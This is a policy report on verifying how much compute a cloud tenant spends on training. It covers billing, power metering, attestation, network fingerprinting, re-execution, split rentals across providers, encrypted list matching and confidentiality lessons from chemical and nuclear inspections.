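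In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated workload classification as deployable now where customers cooperate, but as needing more engineering where they don't. The later experiments support that rating. An operator could reasonably use a classifier to decide which tenants to question, but an authority shouldn't punish a tenant based on the classifier's output alone.

### The accounts for Tenant T

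Once the operator knows that T is training, it has to say how much computation the run used. Compute accounting measures how much computation a job or customer has used and checks that the total adds up. T's run used 86.4 million chip-hours, which is at most 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 30% to 50% utilization, the estimate is 0.9 to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The declaration threshold falls within that range, so billing records alone can't establish whether T had to declare its run.

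Billing records settle many other cases. A customer with fewer than 27.8 million chip-hours on these chips can't have reached 10²⁶ FLOP even at peak speed, so the authority can ignore it unless it also rents elsewhere. A customer that used more than about 139 million chip-hours on one training run would have crossed the threshold even at 20% utilization. T falls between these limits. Both limits assume 16-bit arithmetic, and they halve if the customer uses 8-bit arithmetic throughout.

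Classifying T's workloads can lower the upper bound on its training compute. If T spent a quarter of its chip-hours answering queries with a finished model, the other 64.8 million would give between 0.7 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the same utilization rates. That range would still include the threshold, so the operator needs to measure utilization to narrow it further.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Nvidia's H100 already contains counters that track arithmetic operations. If T's contract lets the operator read them, the operator can replace its guess with a measurement, but it has to choose the right counter. What monitoring software usually calls "GPU utilization" is the share of time a chip is busy, which may be 100% while the chip does only 40% of the arithmetic it could.

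Even the right counter can include repeated calculations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the operations a chip performs from the smaller number that the model strictly requires. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. In training, each fragment of text passes forward through the model and then backward, and the backward pass takes about twice as much computation, for a total of three units. Repeating the whole forward pass to save memory raises the total to four. A counter total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ could therefore come from a run that required only 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations. A treaty has to specify which number it limits, or T and the operator could report correct figures, one a third higher than the other.

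### What a power meter can add

Every operation uses energy, so an authority might hope to work out T's total from the electricity its chips consumed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relationship:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The energy per operation varies widely. On Nvidia A100 chips, measured values ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. Even when an inspector has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range is 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, so an energy reading would fix the number of operations only to within a factor of about two. T's range of 30% to 50% is already narrower than that.

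They also asked how much extra work an operator could hide behind a truthful declaration, as a share of the machine's full capacity. In the worst case, the machine spends 42% of its capacity on declared work, which is close to T's 40%:

hidden share ≤ 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

Here 0.51 picojoules is the lowest energy Kimpson and colleagues allow for a hidden operation, and 0.26 covers uncertainty about the power a chip draws when idle. The result can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. It is an upper limit, so the actual maximum may be lower. In a demonstration, though, they hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity without exceeding the energy that honest work could have used.

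Other checks make the meter much more useful. If inspectors rerun the declared work and measure the energy it uses, the limit falls to 0.34. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the idle power, it falls to 0.059. For a cluster of T's size, 0.41 would amount to 1.3 × 10²⁶ hidden operations, which is above the treaty threshold, while 0.059 would be about 1.8 × 10²⁵. This scaling is only illustrative, because Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and offer no formula for a facility. The lower limits also require inspectors to know the chips' clock speed, which nobody has a deployable way to observe from outside. Without it, rerunning the work leaves the limit at about 1.

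### Tools that could settle the question

More direct tools would examine the job itself or the data going in and out. The table shows what each would require in a shared data center.

| Tool | What the operator provides | What the tenant provides | Can it isolate one tenant? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip attestation | Chips with security features that nobody can switch off | Code and data that the chip can certify | Yes, chip by chip | Limited versions exist; secure ones may need new chips |
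| Network taps inside the cluster | Access to the cables and a map of the network | Code and data to compare with the traffic | Yes, if it has its own servers | Research stage |
| Fingerprinting at the cluster's edge | Monitored exits and storage for all traffic | Its unencrypted data or its keys | Only with help from the allocation log | Design only |
| Analog sensors, such as power probes | Access to racks and the allocation log | Nothing for classification; a declaration for accounting | On its own chips or racks, but not at a facility meter | Tests on single chips |
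| Partial re-execution | Little beyond dates and chip types | Code, data and saved copies of the model | Yes | Small experiments |

On-chip attestation would give the clearest answer. The chip signs a certificate that a particular program ran on particular data and produced a particular result. Attestation can build on confidential computing, hardware protection that keeps a job unreadable to the operator and can prove which software ran. T's certificates would come from T's chips and describe T's job, so other tenants' jobs on nearby racks wouldn't affect them. According to Baker and colleagues, a limited open-source version already exists, but a treaty would need certificates that a tenant can't selectively delete and a hostile state can't forge. They doubt that current hardware can meet this standard. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing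 technologies, and designers usually can't repair a flaw in a chip they have already sold. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Chips could also carry a dedicated meter to count operations. One design in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* would spread 10,000 small security blocks across each chip, which together would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. Developing the meter would take between 18 months and four years, and getting it into enough chips would take another four, so an agreement signed now would have to start without it.

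Network taps avoid the need to trust the chip. Inside the cluster, a tap could log a random sample of what the servers send each other, and inspectors could check whether T's declared program would produce that traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) instead proposes taps where the cluster connects to the outside world. The device would hash everything that enters or leaves, producing short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. The inspectors would receive only the fingerprints, and the operator would keep the data. Later, the inspectors could pick any fingerprint and demand the data behind it, which a separate secure facility would check against the declared work. They would not need to check every record, because if 0.1% are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

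Passive optical splitters would let the operator confirm that inspectors receive only the fingerprints, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues have not built a demonstration device, but they estimate that a small team of engineers could do so in a few months.

The design assumes that a single party runs the cluster and can produce all the data on demand. A cloud operator often can't, because its tenants encrypt their traffic and hold the keys. A law would have to require large tenants to keep both the keys and the data for as long as inspectors might ask for them. The operator would also have to use its allocation log to separate a given tenant's traffic from that of thousands of other customers on the same cables.

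Fingerprinting at the edge also works better for inference, which it was designed for, than for training. T's run might send out very little for 90 days. It would become visible when T moved the finished model off the campus, because one trillion parameters at two bytes each make a two-terabyte file that T would have to account for. If T kept the model on the campus and served customers from there, that file would never cross the tap. Inspectors would then have to detect the training indirectly, by noticing that the answers leaving the building came from a model T had never declared.

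Sensors can isolate T only if they sit close enough to T's chips. T rents whole servers, so a probe on each server or rack would measure only T, although covering 40,000 chips would take a lot of installation work. Probes this sensitive might also pick up T's trade secrets. In many clouds, tenants share equipment more closely. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models a pool of chips in which inference has priority and training uses whatever is left over. In such a pool, a chip may work for several tenants in an afternoon. A probe would show that the chip was training at 2 p.m., but the authority would need the operator's log to find out for whom. If the operator is also under suspicion, the authority would need to check the log too, for example against the bills tenants received.

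Partial re-execution needs the least from the operator and the most from the tenant. T would give inspectors its code, its data and the copies of the model it saved during training. The inspectors would pick random stretches of training between two saved copies, rerun them on computers they trust, and check whether the results nearly matched T's. Other tenants wouldn't be involved, because the inspectors would be examining T's job and not the hall.

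The amount of computation is manageable if the stretches are short. Rerunning 20 one-hour stretches of T's run would take 800,000 chip-hours, just under 1% of the original. On a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips, that would take more than a month. With six-minute stretches, it would take a little over three days.

A dishonest tenant might try to invent a training history that passes the test. Baker and colleagues list defenses, including a random order for the training data, which makes a false history much harder to construct. Researchers have tried these defenses only in limited experiments. Random ordering doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces its data during training. Rerunning a declared job can't reveal an undeclared one, so inspectors would also need sensors or the operator's records.

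Re-execution would give the authority the number missing from T's bills. If the sampled stretches showed that 40,000 chips perform about 5.8 × 10²² operations in an hour, the authority could multiply by the 2,160 hours in the rental and get 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. But T would have to hand over its code, data and saved models, and the operator can't do that for it. If T refused, the authority would know only that the total was between 0.9 and 1.6 × 10²⁶. The law would need a rule for that case, and the simplest is to presume that a tenant whose range includes the threshold has crossed it unless the tenant provides evidence that it hasn't.

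## Tenants who rent from several providers

The methods for tracing a job rely on one operator having all the records. If a tenant rents from three operators, each has only some of the records. Even if all three report accurately, the authority may miss a training run above the treaty's declaration threshold.

### The largest customers

AI developers commonly rent from several operators. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 commits it to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Forlini reports further agreements with SpaceX, and Cape Fear Advisors describe one with CoreWeave.

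OpenAI has no public filing of its own, so the figures for its contracts are less certain. Two of the figures below come from AIStockWire's contract tracker, *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), and the TensorWave figure comes from *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026).

| Tenant | Supplier | Size | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
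| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Signed May to October 2026, running through 2029 |
| Anthropic | CoreWeave | Reported $6.8 billion | Several years |
| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion | Part of the Stargate project |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | Agreed October 2025 |
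| OpenAI | TensorWave | 457 megawatts of AMD chips | Six years, reported November 2026 |

Amazon also supplies OpenAI. AIStockWire counts $248 billion in Amazon contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If the tracker counts Anthropic at its minimum, OpenAI's share is about $138 billion.

An authority couldn't build its list of suppliers from documents like these. The CoreWeave contract appears in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's securities filings, as Cape Fear Advisors point out. The totals also change quickly. Anthropic's obligations rose from $895.4 billion in the filing of 2 November to $900.9 billion eight days later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

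Anthropic has built software that decides which jobs to run on which chips across its cloud providers. Forlini reports that this lowers the company's costs and its dependence on any one provider. Anthropic's logs therefore probably record where each job ran, while each provider's logs cover only its own machines.

Splitting work among providers hides little when the customer is this large. Microsoft's contract has the smallest minimum of the three clouds, averaging $6.7 billion a year. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy about 3.4 billion chip-hours, more than 70 times the 46 million filing threshold in the two-declaration scheme described earlier. Each of the three clouds would therefore have to report Anthropic separately. Splitting is a more serious problem when a tenant's contracts are each a little too small to report.

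### Three contracts below the threshold

Suppose Tenant T doesn't rent 40,000 chips on one campus, but rents 16,000 from each of three operators for the same 90 days. T trains one model on all 48,000. At 40% utilization, each operator supplies:

16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The total is 1.5 × 10²⁶, and the run crosses the declaration threshold of 10²⁶ on day 61. No operator could detect this from its own records, because even at 60% utilization, the top of the typical range, each would have supplied only 7.5 × 10²⁵. Each contract is for 34.6 million chip-hours, which is below the 46 million that would require a filing, so the authority might never learn about T. The "linked data centers" test in the US export rule probably wouldn't help, because three competitors don't normally run their networks as a unified whole.

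One response is to lower the trigger. It would have to fall to about 15 million chip-hours to catch a run split three ways, and to 4.6 million to catch one split ten ways. The lower figure is roughly 2,100 chips running for 90 days, or $9 million of computing, and many companies with no interest in giant models spend that much.

Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that a well-chosen threshold would discourage developers from splitting a run between operators. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computation as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's largest models, a developer would need more than ten operators to keep each share below it. Few operators have that much capacity, and coordinating that many without attracting attention would be very difficult. The argument holds for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP but not for T's run, which is only 1.5 times the threshold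 and would fit within two operators' limits. It also weakens as more neoclouds acquire large clusters.

### What to add together

Adding up everything T rents would give the right answer in this example, but it would often be wrong. T's three contracts could represent any of these situations:

- **One run across three sites.** The sites train the same model at the same time and exchange updates. The total is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and T has to declare it.
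- **Successive stages of one model.** T trains the model at operator A, copies it to B for further training, and finishes it at C. The total is the same, although the three sites never communicate with each other during training.
- **Unrelated projects.** T trains a chatbot, a weather model and a model of protein structures. Each uses 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and none needs a declaration.

A recital of the EU AI Act already adds together all computation meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. An AI agreement needs a similar definition, because otherwise a developer could call each stage of development a new run.

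Renting in stages also affects how long the authority has to keep its figures. If T rents from A in the winter, B in the spring and C in the summer, it never has more than 16,000 chips at once, so a register of current rentals would never show anything unusual. The authority would have to add up each tenant's chip-hours over a longer period, perhaps two years.

A company may also sell a model between stages of training. If T trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sells it to another company, which adds 6 × 10²⁵, neither company has crossed the threshold by itself. European Commission guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. For a treaty that limits training, it would be simpler to keep one running total for each model, regardless of who owns it. The buyer would have to get the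 total from the seller and add its own computation.

Unrelated projects are the most common case, so a rule that didn't distinguish them from a single project would annoy many honest companies. If the authority presumes a single project, T needs a practical way to show otherwise. It could produce saved copies of three models with different sizes and structures, or storage records showing that no model file moved from one operator to another. This burden would fall only on tenants whose combined rentals pass the trigger.

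### Training over distant sites

Whether T could run one job across three companies' data centers depends on how much data the sites have to exchange. The chips in an ordinary training run exchange data constantly. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* explains that some proposals for policing AI agreements would restrict the connections between groups of chips, on the assumption that large-scale training needs high bandwidth all the time.

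Researchers have been weakening that assumption since 2023, when Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In tests with eight groups of chips, DiLoCo matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the changes in pieces while training continues. It reduced the required bandwidth about a hundredfold on models with billions of parameters.

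A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is 16 trillion bits. If T's sites exchanged that much every ten seconds, each would need a connection of 1.6 trillion bits per second. If they exchanged it 500 times less often, 3.2 billion bits per second would be enough, and companies can rent connections of that speed between cities. This rough calculation assumes that a result from small models also applies to a very large one, which the DiLoCo experiments didn't test.

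The best-known public example of training over the internet is INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect completed in late 2024. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on one trillion tokens, using up to 14 servers across three continents. The chips spent 96% of the time computing when they were all in the United States, and 83% when they were spread across three continents. If T lost 17% of its computing, its 48,000 chips would still perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the threshold. But INTELLECT-1 used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, 2,500 times less than T's run, so T's loss might differ.

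Google has trained much larger models across several data centers. According to its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models, it trained the largest one this way, with the chips working in step over Google's own network. That is easier than using three competitors' sites, because one company controls all the machines and the cables between them.

T's case falls between these examples. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that recent methods could allow frontier-scale training on scattered hardware, and that regulations have to be able to detect it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that without restrictions, developers will probably prefer a few large data centers, but once an agreement prohibits large runs, those who break it are likely to spread them out. They give a site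 with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could contribute to such a run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers.

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory or size of sites too small to monitor, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. In T's case, the authority needs a way to combine the three operators' records rather than such intrusive measures, since all three are large enough for it to know about them already.

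Classifiers probably can't replace those records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that classifiers become less accurate when a customer spreads training over several providers. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, are more hopeful about catching workloads that a developer has split to avoid regulation. Their method relies on assumptions about what cloud providers can measure, so operators would still need to test it on real customers.

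Some training runs have no single tenant. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes training that one developer distributes over several clusters from decentralized training, in which a community contributes the chips. INTELLECT-1 drew on 30 independent contributors, none of whom controlled the whole run. For such projects, the duty to declare should fall on whoever combines the updates and keeps the shared copy of the model.

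### Recognizing the same customer

The authority can add up T's rentals only if it recognizes T in each contract. T might sign one contract in its own name, a second through a research subsidiary in Singapore, and a third through a new company called Blue Lake. A search for "T" would find only the first contract.

A legal entity identifier (LEI) solves the simplest part of this problem. It is a 20-character code that identifies one registered company in a public database of more than two million. Banks and traders already use LEIs to report financial transactions. A company's record can also list its direct and ultimate parents, which are usually the companies that include its results in their own accounts. If the law required an LEI for every large rental, the Singapore subsidiary's record should lead to T.

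Blue Lake is harder to connect to T, because T may control it through a friendly investor and leave it out of T's accounts. The operator then has to look for the beneficial owner, the person or entity that ultimately owns or controls the customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that chip exporters in high-risk cases collect the customer's registration number, ownership structure, shareholding percentages and directors' names. Automated services would then search corporate records for hidden links. Cloud operators could make the same checks. The paper cautions that these services depend on the quality of their data, and that a sophisticated company can still hide behind a complicated structure.

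Governments don't always collect ownership information either. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners to a new federal database, so a US operator has to rely largely on what the customer tells it.

Ownership rules can also link companies that should be counted separately. Many countries treat anyone with 25% of a company as a beneficial owner. If one fund held 30% of two rival developers, a simple matching program might add their computing together, even though the rivals would not share models. It would be better to combine companies only when the same person or parent controls them, and to treat smaller shareholdings as a reason to ask questions.

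Ownership records will not show a joint project between unrelated companies. The authority could issue a reference number for each large model, as well as for each rental, and require everyone who trains the model to declare its number. If T and a university trained one model on separately rented chips, both would include the model's number in their declarations.

### Four ways to find the total

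Most current rules depend on developers' own figures for the computation they use. The EU, US and British approaches that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews all relied on such figures and had no independent technical way to check them. The alternatives are for operators to report to a national register, for states to exchange those reports, or for operators to compare encrypted lists.

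| Method | Who learns T's total | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| T reports its total | T's national authority | T already has the figure | T can leave out an operator |
| Operators report to a national register | The host state's authority | It doesn't depend on T's honesty | It misses operators abroad |
| States exchange records through an international body | The body, and perhaps T's home state | It covers every member state | It misses operators in other states |
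| Operators compare encrypted lists | The authority, if T passes the trigger | No operator shows its customer list to a rival | It fails if an operator omits T or records the wrong identity |

In the two-declaration scheme, T's declaration lists its other providers. It should come first, because only T can say whether its three rentals served one model. But if T left an operator off the list, the authority wouldn't know to look for that operator.

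A national register would close that gap for operators in the same country. Suppose the law requires operators to report every rental of 1,000 chips or more. T would appear in the register three times, and the authority would add up 103.7 million chip-hours, more than twice the amount that requires a declaration. To keep 48,000 chips out of the register, T would have to divide them among at least 49 operators. The low reporting threshold would bring in many more tenants, but the register would list only a name, a number of chips and two dates for most of them. A tenant would have to declare its jobs only if its total across all operators reached the amount that requires a declaration.

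Operators could also leave T out, by accident or on purpose. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register of chips and their owners, which an authority could compare with the list of rentals. If an operator owns 60,000 chips and accounts for only 44,000, an auditor would ask about the other 16,000. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest auditing how much computing cloud providers supply to customers, which they rate as new, of medium effectiveness and relatively invasive.

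A register in one country is of limited use if T's operators are in Virginia, Ireland and Malaysia. Heim and colleagues suggest an international body similar to the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. The Task Force sets standards and assesses whether countries meet them, but it doesn't keep a list of bank customers. An AI body would also need the power to receive tenants' identifiers and chip-hours and total the hours for each tenant.

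They also propose that, between allies, an American operator could report to the government of the country where the customer is based. T's home government would then receive all three reports. This makes sense for friendly governments with strict privacy laws. Between rivals, the evidence would go to the government most likely to be helping T hide the run, so the international body should receive the same figures. The legal limits on sending customer records abroad are a separate problem.

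States outside the agreement would report nothing. Members could require their own companies to disclose what they rent in those states, and could treat a missing report as a reason to inspect a company's other sites.

### How operators could compare lists without showing them

Heim and colleagues also mention a technical system that would let operators exchange information privately, but don't specify one. A possible design uses encryption in which the order of the locks doesn't matter. With operators A, B and C, it would work like this:

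1. Each operator lists its large customers by the identifier of their ultimate parent, with the chip-hours each has used.
2. Each operator turns the identifiers into numbers by the same public formula, so T has the same number on every list.
3. Each operator locks the numbers on its list with its own secret key and passes the list to the others. They add their locks and mix up the order of the entries.
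4. When all three locks are on, T has the same code on every list, but nobody can tell that the code means T.
5. The chip-hours travel with the codes, encrypted so that others can add them but only the authority can read them. A contractor adds the entries with matching codes and sends the authority the sums.
6. If a sum passes the trigger, the authority puts its own lock on the code and asks the operators to remove theirs. It then removes its own lock and looks up the number in the public database of companies.

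The matching works because raising a number to one power and then another gives the same answer in either order. In a toy version, T's number is 2, A's key is 3 and B's key is 5, and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23:

A then B: 2³ = 8, and 8⁵ leaves a remainder of 16

B then A: 2⁵ leaves a remainder of 9, and 9³ leaves a remainder of 16

Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so working backward to the keys is impractical. The secret locks are necessary because the list of companies is public. If operators applied only the public formula, a rival could apply it to all two million identifiers and identify every company on an operator's list.

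Google released software in 2019 that lets two organizations match lists and add up related figures in a similar way, so the basic method isn't new. Cloud operators would have to extend the method to many companies and agree on identifiers, dates and units, because adding chip-hours that were measured differently would produce a meaningless sum.

Encryption can't hide everything when there are so few customers. If operator A has only two tenants with 16,000 chips and learns that one of them also rents from B, it may guess which one. The results should therefore go to the authority, not to the operators. Competition authorities would probably insist on this too.

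A country with a good national register has little need for such a system, since its authority can already read the names. The system would be more useful between countries that don't trust each other. American and Chinese authorities could compare their registers and learn only which companies had passed the trigger in the two countries combined. Each would still have to trust the other to enter its records honestly, so they would also need inspections.

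### What banks have learned about split transactions

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In the United States, a bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. It must also add up the transactions it knows one person made on the same day, including at different branches. Splitting a deposit to avoid the report is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the money comes from a legal source. Heim and colleagues use the same word for when a customer divides a training run among data centers or cloud providers to evade regulations.

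The threshold for entering a rental in a national register of chip rentals should be much lower than the threshold for declaring a training run. Otherwise, a tenant could split a run among several providers and keep each rental too small to register. Bank reporting has the same weakness. A bank can add up a customer's cash deposits at its own branches but not at a competitor's. The government agency that receives the banks' reports can combine them, as a register could for chip rentals, but deposits just below the limit at three banks may produce no report unless someone becomes suspicious.

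Low reporting triggers and heavy penalties encourage excessive reporting. US financial institutions filed about 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions in the 2023 fiscal year, along with 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity. A bank risks a fine for missing a criminal but rarely suffers for reporting an innocent customer, so it has reason to report when in doubt. Cloud operators would face the same incentives and might overwhelm the authority with reports about ordinary customers.

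Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose the register contains 2,000 tenants, five of whom have secretly split a training run. A test that catches all five and wrongly flags 5% of the others would produce about 105 alarms, 100 of them false. That many false alarms would be tolerable if each led to a letter asking what the chips were for, but not if the operator had to close the account.

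Officials could look into 105 large tenants a year, whereas nobody can personally investigate millions of cash deposits at banks. Computing split among several sites also leaves more evidence than money split among several banks. Deposits at three banks become one sum as soon as the owner spends them, but computing at three sites produces one model only if the sites exchange data or pass on a saved copy, and an investigator can ask for records of those transfers.

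The crime of structuring would be harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI have good commercial reasons to use many suppliers, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a tenant had chosen three operators to avoid a declaration. A law could instead let tenants rent wherever they like and punish those who leave an operator out of their declaration. The prosecutor would then need only the declaration, the missing operator's invoice and evidence that the tenant knew about the contract.

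## Commercial confidentiality

Nearly every way of checking a training run reveals something a company would rather keep confidential. If an authority asks Tenant T what its 40,000 chips are for, T would have to describe its next product to answer honestly. The harm depends on which fact is revealed and who learns it.

### What could leak, and to whom

| Information | Who has it already | What a rival could do with it |
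|---|---|---|
| Number of chips on the campus, and how many are idle | Operator | Undercut the operator when it is short of customers |
| Floor plan and network map | Site owner, operator, contractors | Plan a theft or sabotage |
| Prices and discounts | Operator; each tenant for its own contract | Underbid, or demand the same terms |
| Customer list | Operator | Approach the customers |
| T's chips and rental dates | T, operator | Guess when T will release a model, and how large it could be |
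| Model size and amount of training data | T | Copy T's recipe |
| Code and training methods | T | Save months of research |
| Model weights (the trained values of its parameters) | T, on the operator's disks | Use the model without paying to train it |
| Names and usage of other tenants | Operator | Learn that a competitor is expanding |

A rival could work out some of these facts from others. For example, it could calculate how much training data T used from T's total FLOP and number of parameters. The weights are the worst thing to lose, because they fit in a two-terabyte file and anyone who copies it gets the product of $173 million of computing.

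The operator learns little new from an inspection unless it handles T's declaration, and that is a concern if it also trains models. T's home government is less likely to be a rival, and T can usually sue it, but a database of every large developer's plans would be an obvious target for hackers. Foreign inspectors are a bigger worry because the governments that nominate them may support T's competitors. The competitors take no part in an inspection, so they would have to get the information from one of these other parties.

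### What companies told the US government

The fullest record of industry's objections is the set of comments companies filed in April 2024 on the Commerce Department's proposal to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report their large training runs. The comment period for the November 2026 export rule is still open, and no trade association's filing appears to be public yet. Companies will probably raise similar objections, since Johnson quotes the rule as requiring "robust due diligence" from chip exporters and foreign chip factories as well as data centers.

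SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, wrote that customers regard details of their models as "extremely sensitive and confidential" and would be very unlikely to share them with a cloud provider. The provider normally sees only how much computing a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure. Companies would also have to renegotiate their existing contracts, which don't provide for reports on these details.

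The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, went further and said that providers "do not have the means to monitor customer workloads". Yet in the same filing it praises providers for using automated analysis of metadata to compare an account's behavior with its history. The two statements are consistent only if "monitor" means finding out what a job is for. The filing is weak evidence that providers can't count chips or notice a sudden jump in usage. According to Heim and colleagues, providers often collect a wide range of data on their customers and workloads.

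Not every provider opposed the checks. BSA (2024), a software association that includes Microsoft, Oracle and IBM but not Amazon or Google, wrote that know-your-customer rules "can play an important role" in overseeing AI if they target the most capable models. It suggested that large foreign customers report their computing directly to the US government, with the provider left to "simply check" that they had. This resembles the two-declaration scheme, in which the operator learns only that the tenant has filed. BSA also wanted governments to exchange developers' reports through an international framework.

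BSA's proposal on record keeping would be harder to accept. BSA asked Commerce to cut the retention period from two years to at most 90 days, arguing that stored customer information attracts thieves. An operator following that rule would have deleted its record of a winter rental by summer, so an authority couldn't add up the chip-hours for a model that T trained in stages. A law could let operators delete payment details and internet addresses after 90 days but require them to keep the tenant's identifier and chip-hours for two years.

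The January 2024 proposal in the Federal Register (2024) called for limits on third parties' access to the customer information that providers collected. An AI agreement would also need to limit what governments do with the information after they receive it.

#### Cost

Cost estimates vary widely. Commerce expected an identity check to take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a 2022 survey of banks in which a review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. One of its members estimated that a small provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program. SIIA estimated the industry's cost at $2.5 billion a year, assuming that cloud companies would spend the same share of revenue as US banks, about 5.2%.

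These figures support reasonable objections to a rule that covers every blog and web shop, which is how the coalition read the proposal, but they are much less relevant to an agreement on large training runs. Checking 2,000 large tenants at $4,500 each would cost $9 million, and T's check would cost less than 0.003% of its bill. The delay is a more serious problem, because a 210-day review would last more than twice as long as T's run. Operators would have to start the check while they were still negotiating the contract.

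A small operator with one large tenant would still pay the whole set-up cost. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called the identity checks "costly, burdensome (especially to small businesses)" and asked for lighter duties for smaller or less risky providers. An authority could run the checks for such operators and charge the tenant.

A second proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have made companies report on their models and computing clusters. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also considered quarterly reports unjustified and recommended annual ones. T could start and finish its run between two annual reports, so an agreement would do better to require a report for each large rental, and none in periods without one.

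#### Lost foreign customers

Eleven trade associations warned in a joint letter (CCIA, 2024) that reports on large AI models would "undermine trust in U.S. IaaS providers". They asked Commerce to limit the reports to countries of concern. SIIA expected foreign customers to move to foreign providers or to their own machines. Such a loss is plausible, but none of these filings names a customer that left or estimates how many would.

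Fortune (2024) reported that cloud companies feared a disadvantage if allied countries did not adopt comparable measures. An international agreement would remove most of that disadvantage, since operators in every member state would have the same duties. T could still move to a non-member if it could find 40,000 chips there. The exemption for allies that the associations wanted would be a mistake in a treaty, because a member would then have no figures for its allies' largest runs.

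An agreement would strengthen CCIA's (2024) objection that foreign governments might copy the US rule or demand the information that providers had collected. If 50 states joined, each of their governments could ask for files on large tenants, so the treaty would have to specify what they may ask for.

*Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommended that Commerce proceed with customer identification first and explain the purpose of AI monitoring more clearly. Starting with identity checks would suit an AI agreement too, because they reveal nothing about a tenant's methods.

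### How chemical and nuclear inspectors keep secrets

Chemical companies had similar fears about letting foreign inspectors into their plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses these in its Confidentiality Annex. The OPCW may request only the information it needs and must inspect in the least intrusive way that still achieves the inspection's aims. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after their employment ends. A state can also reject individual inspectors in advance.

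Under the OPCW's rules, the state that supplies information decides whether it is confidential, and the director-general can also classify it. Companies cannot classify information themselves. This would be awkward for T if it rented chips abroad, because the host state would decide how to label T's secrets. A national law could let tenants mark their own information and require the authority to pass the label on.

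Managed access governs what inspectors see on site. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It can also let inspectors choose a random sample of buildings to enter instead of entering all of them. The two sides negotiate access. If the host refuses access to an area, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way, and the inspectors record how far it cooperated. The OPCW's Executive Council then considers their report. No state appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection, so the procedure has been tested only in exercises. Routine industrial inspections, of which there have been thousands, use many of the same protections.

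The IAEA has dealt with secrets as valuable as T's. The design of a gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, is a trade secret that could also help someone build a bomb. In the early 1980s, six countries or groups of countries worked out arrangements with inspectors for access to centrifuge halls. Inspectors can enter at short notice, typically within two hours, but must follow an agreed route that limits what they see. The IAEA can also examine especially sensitive design information at the state's premises and leave it there. A similar rule could allow T's code to stay in a room on the campus.

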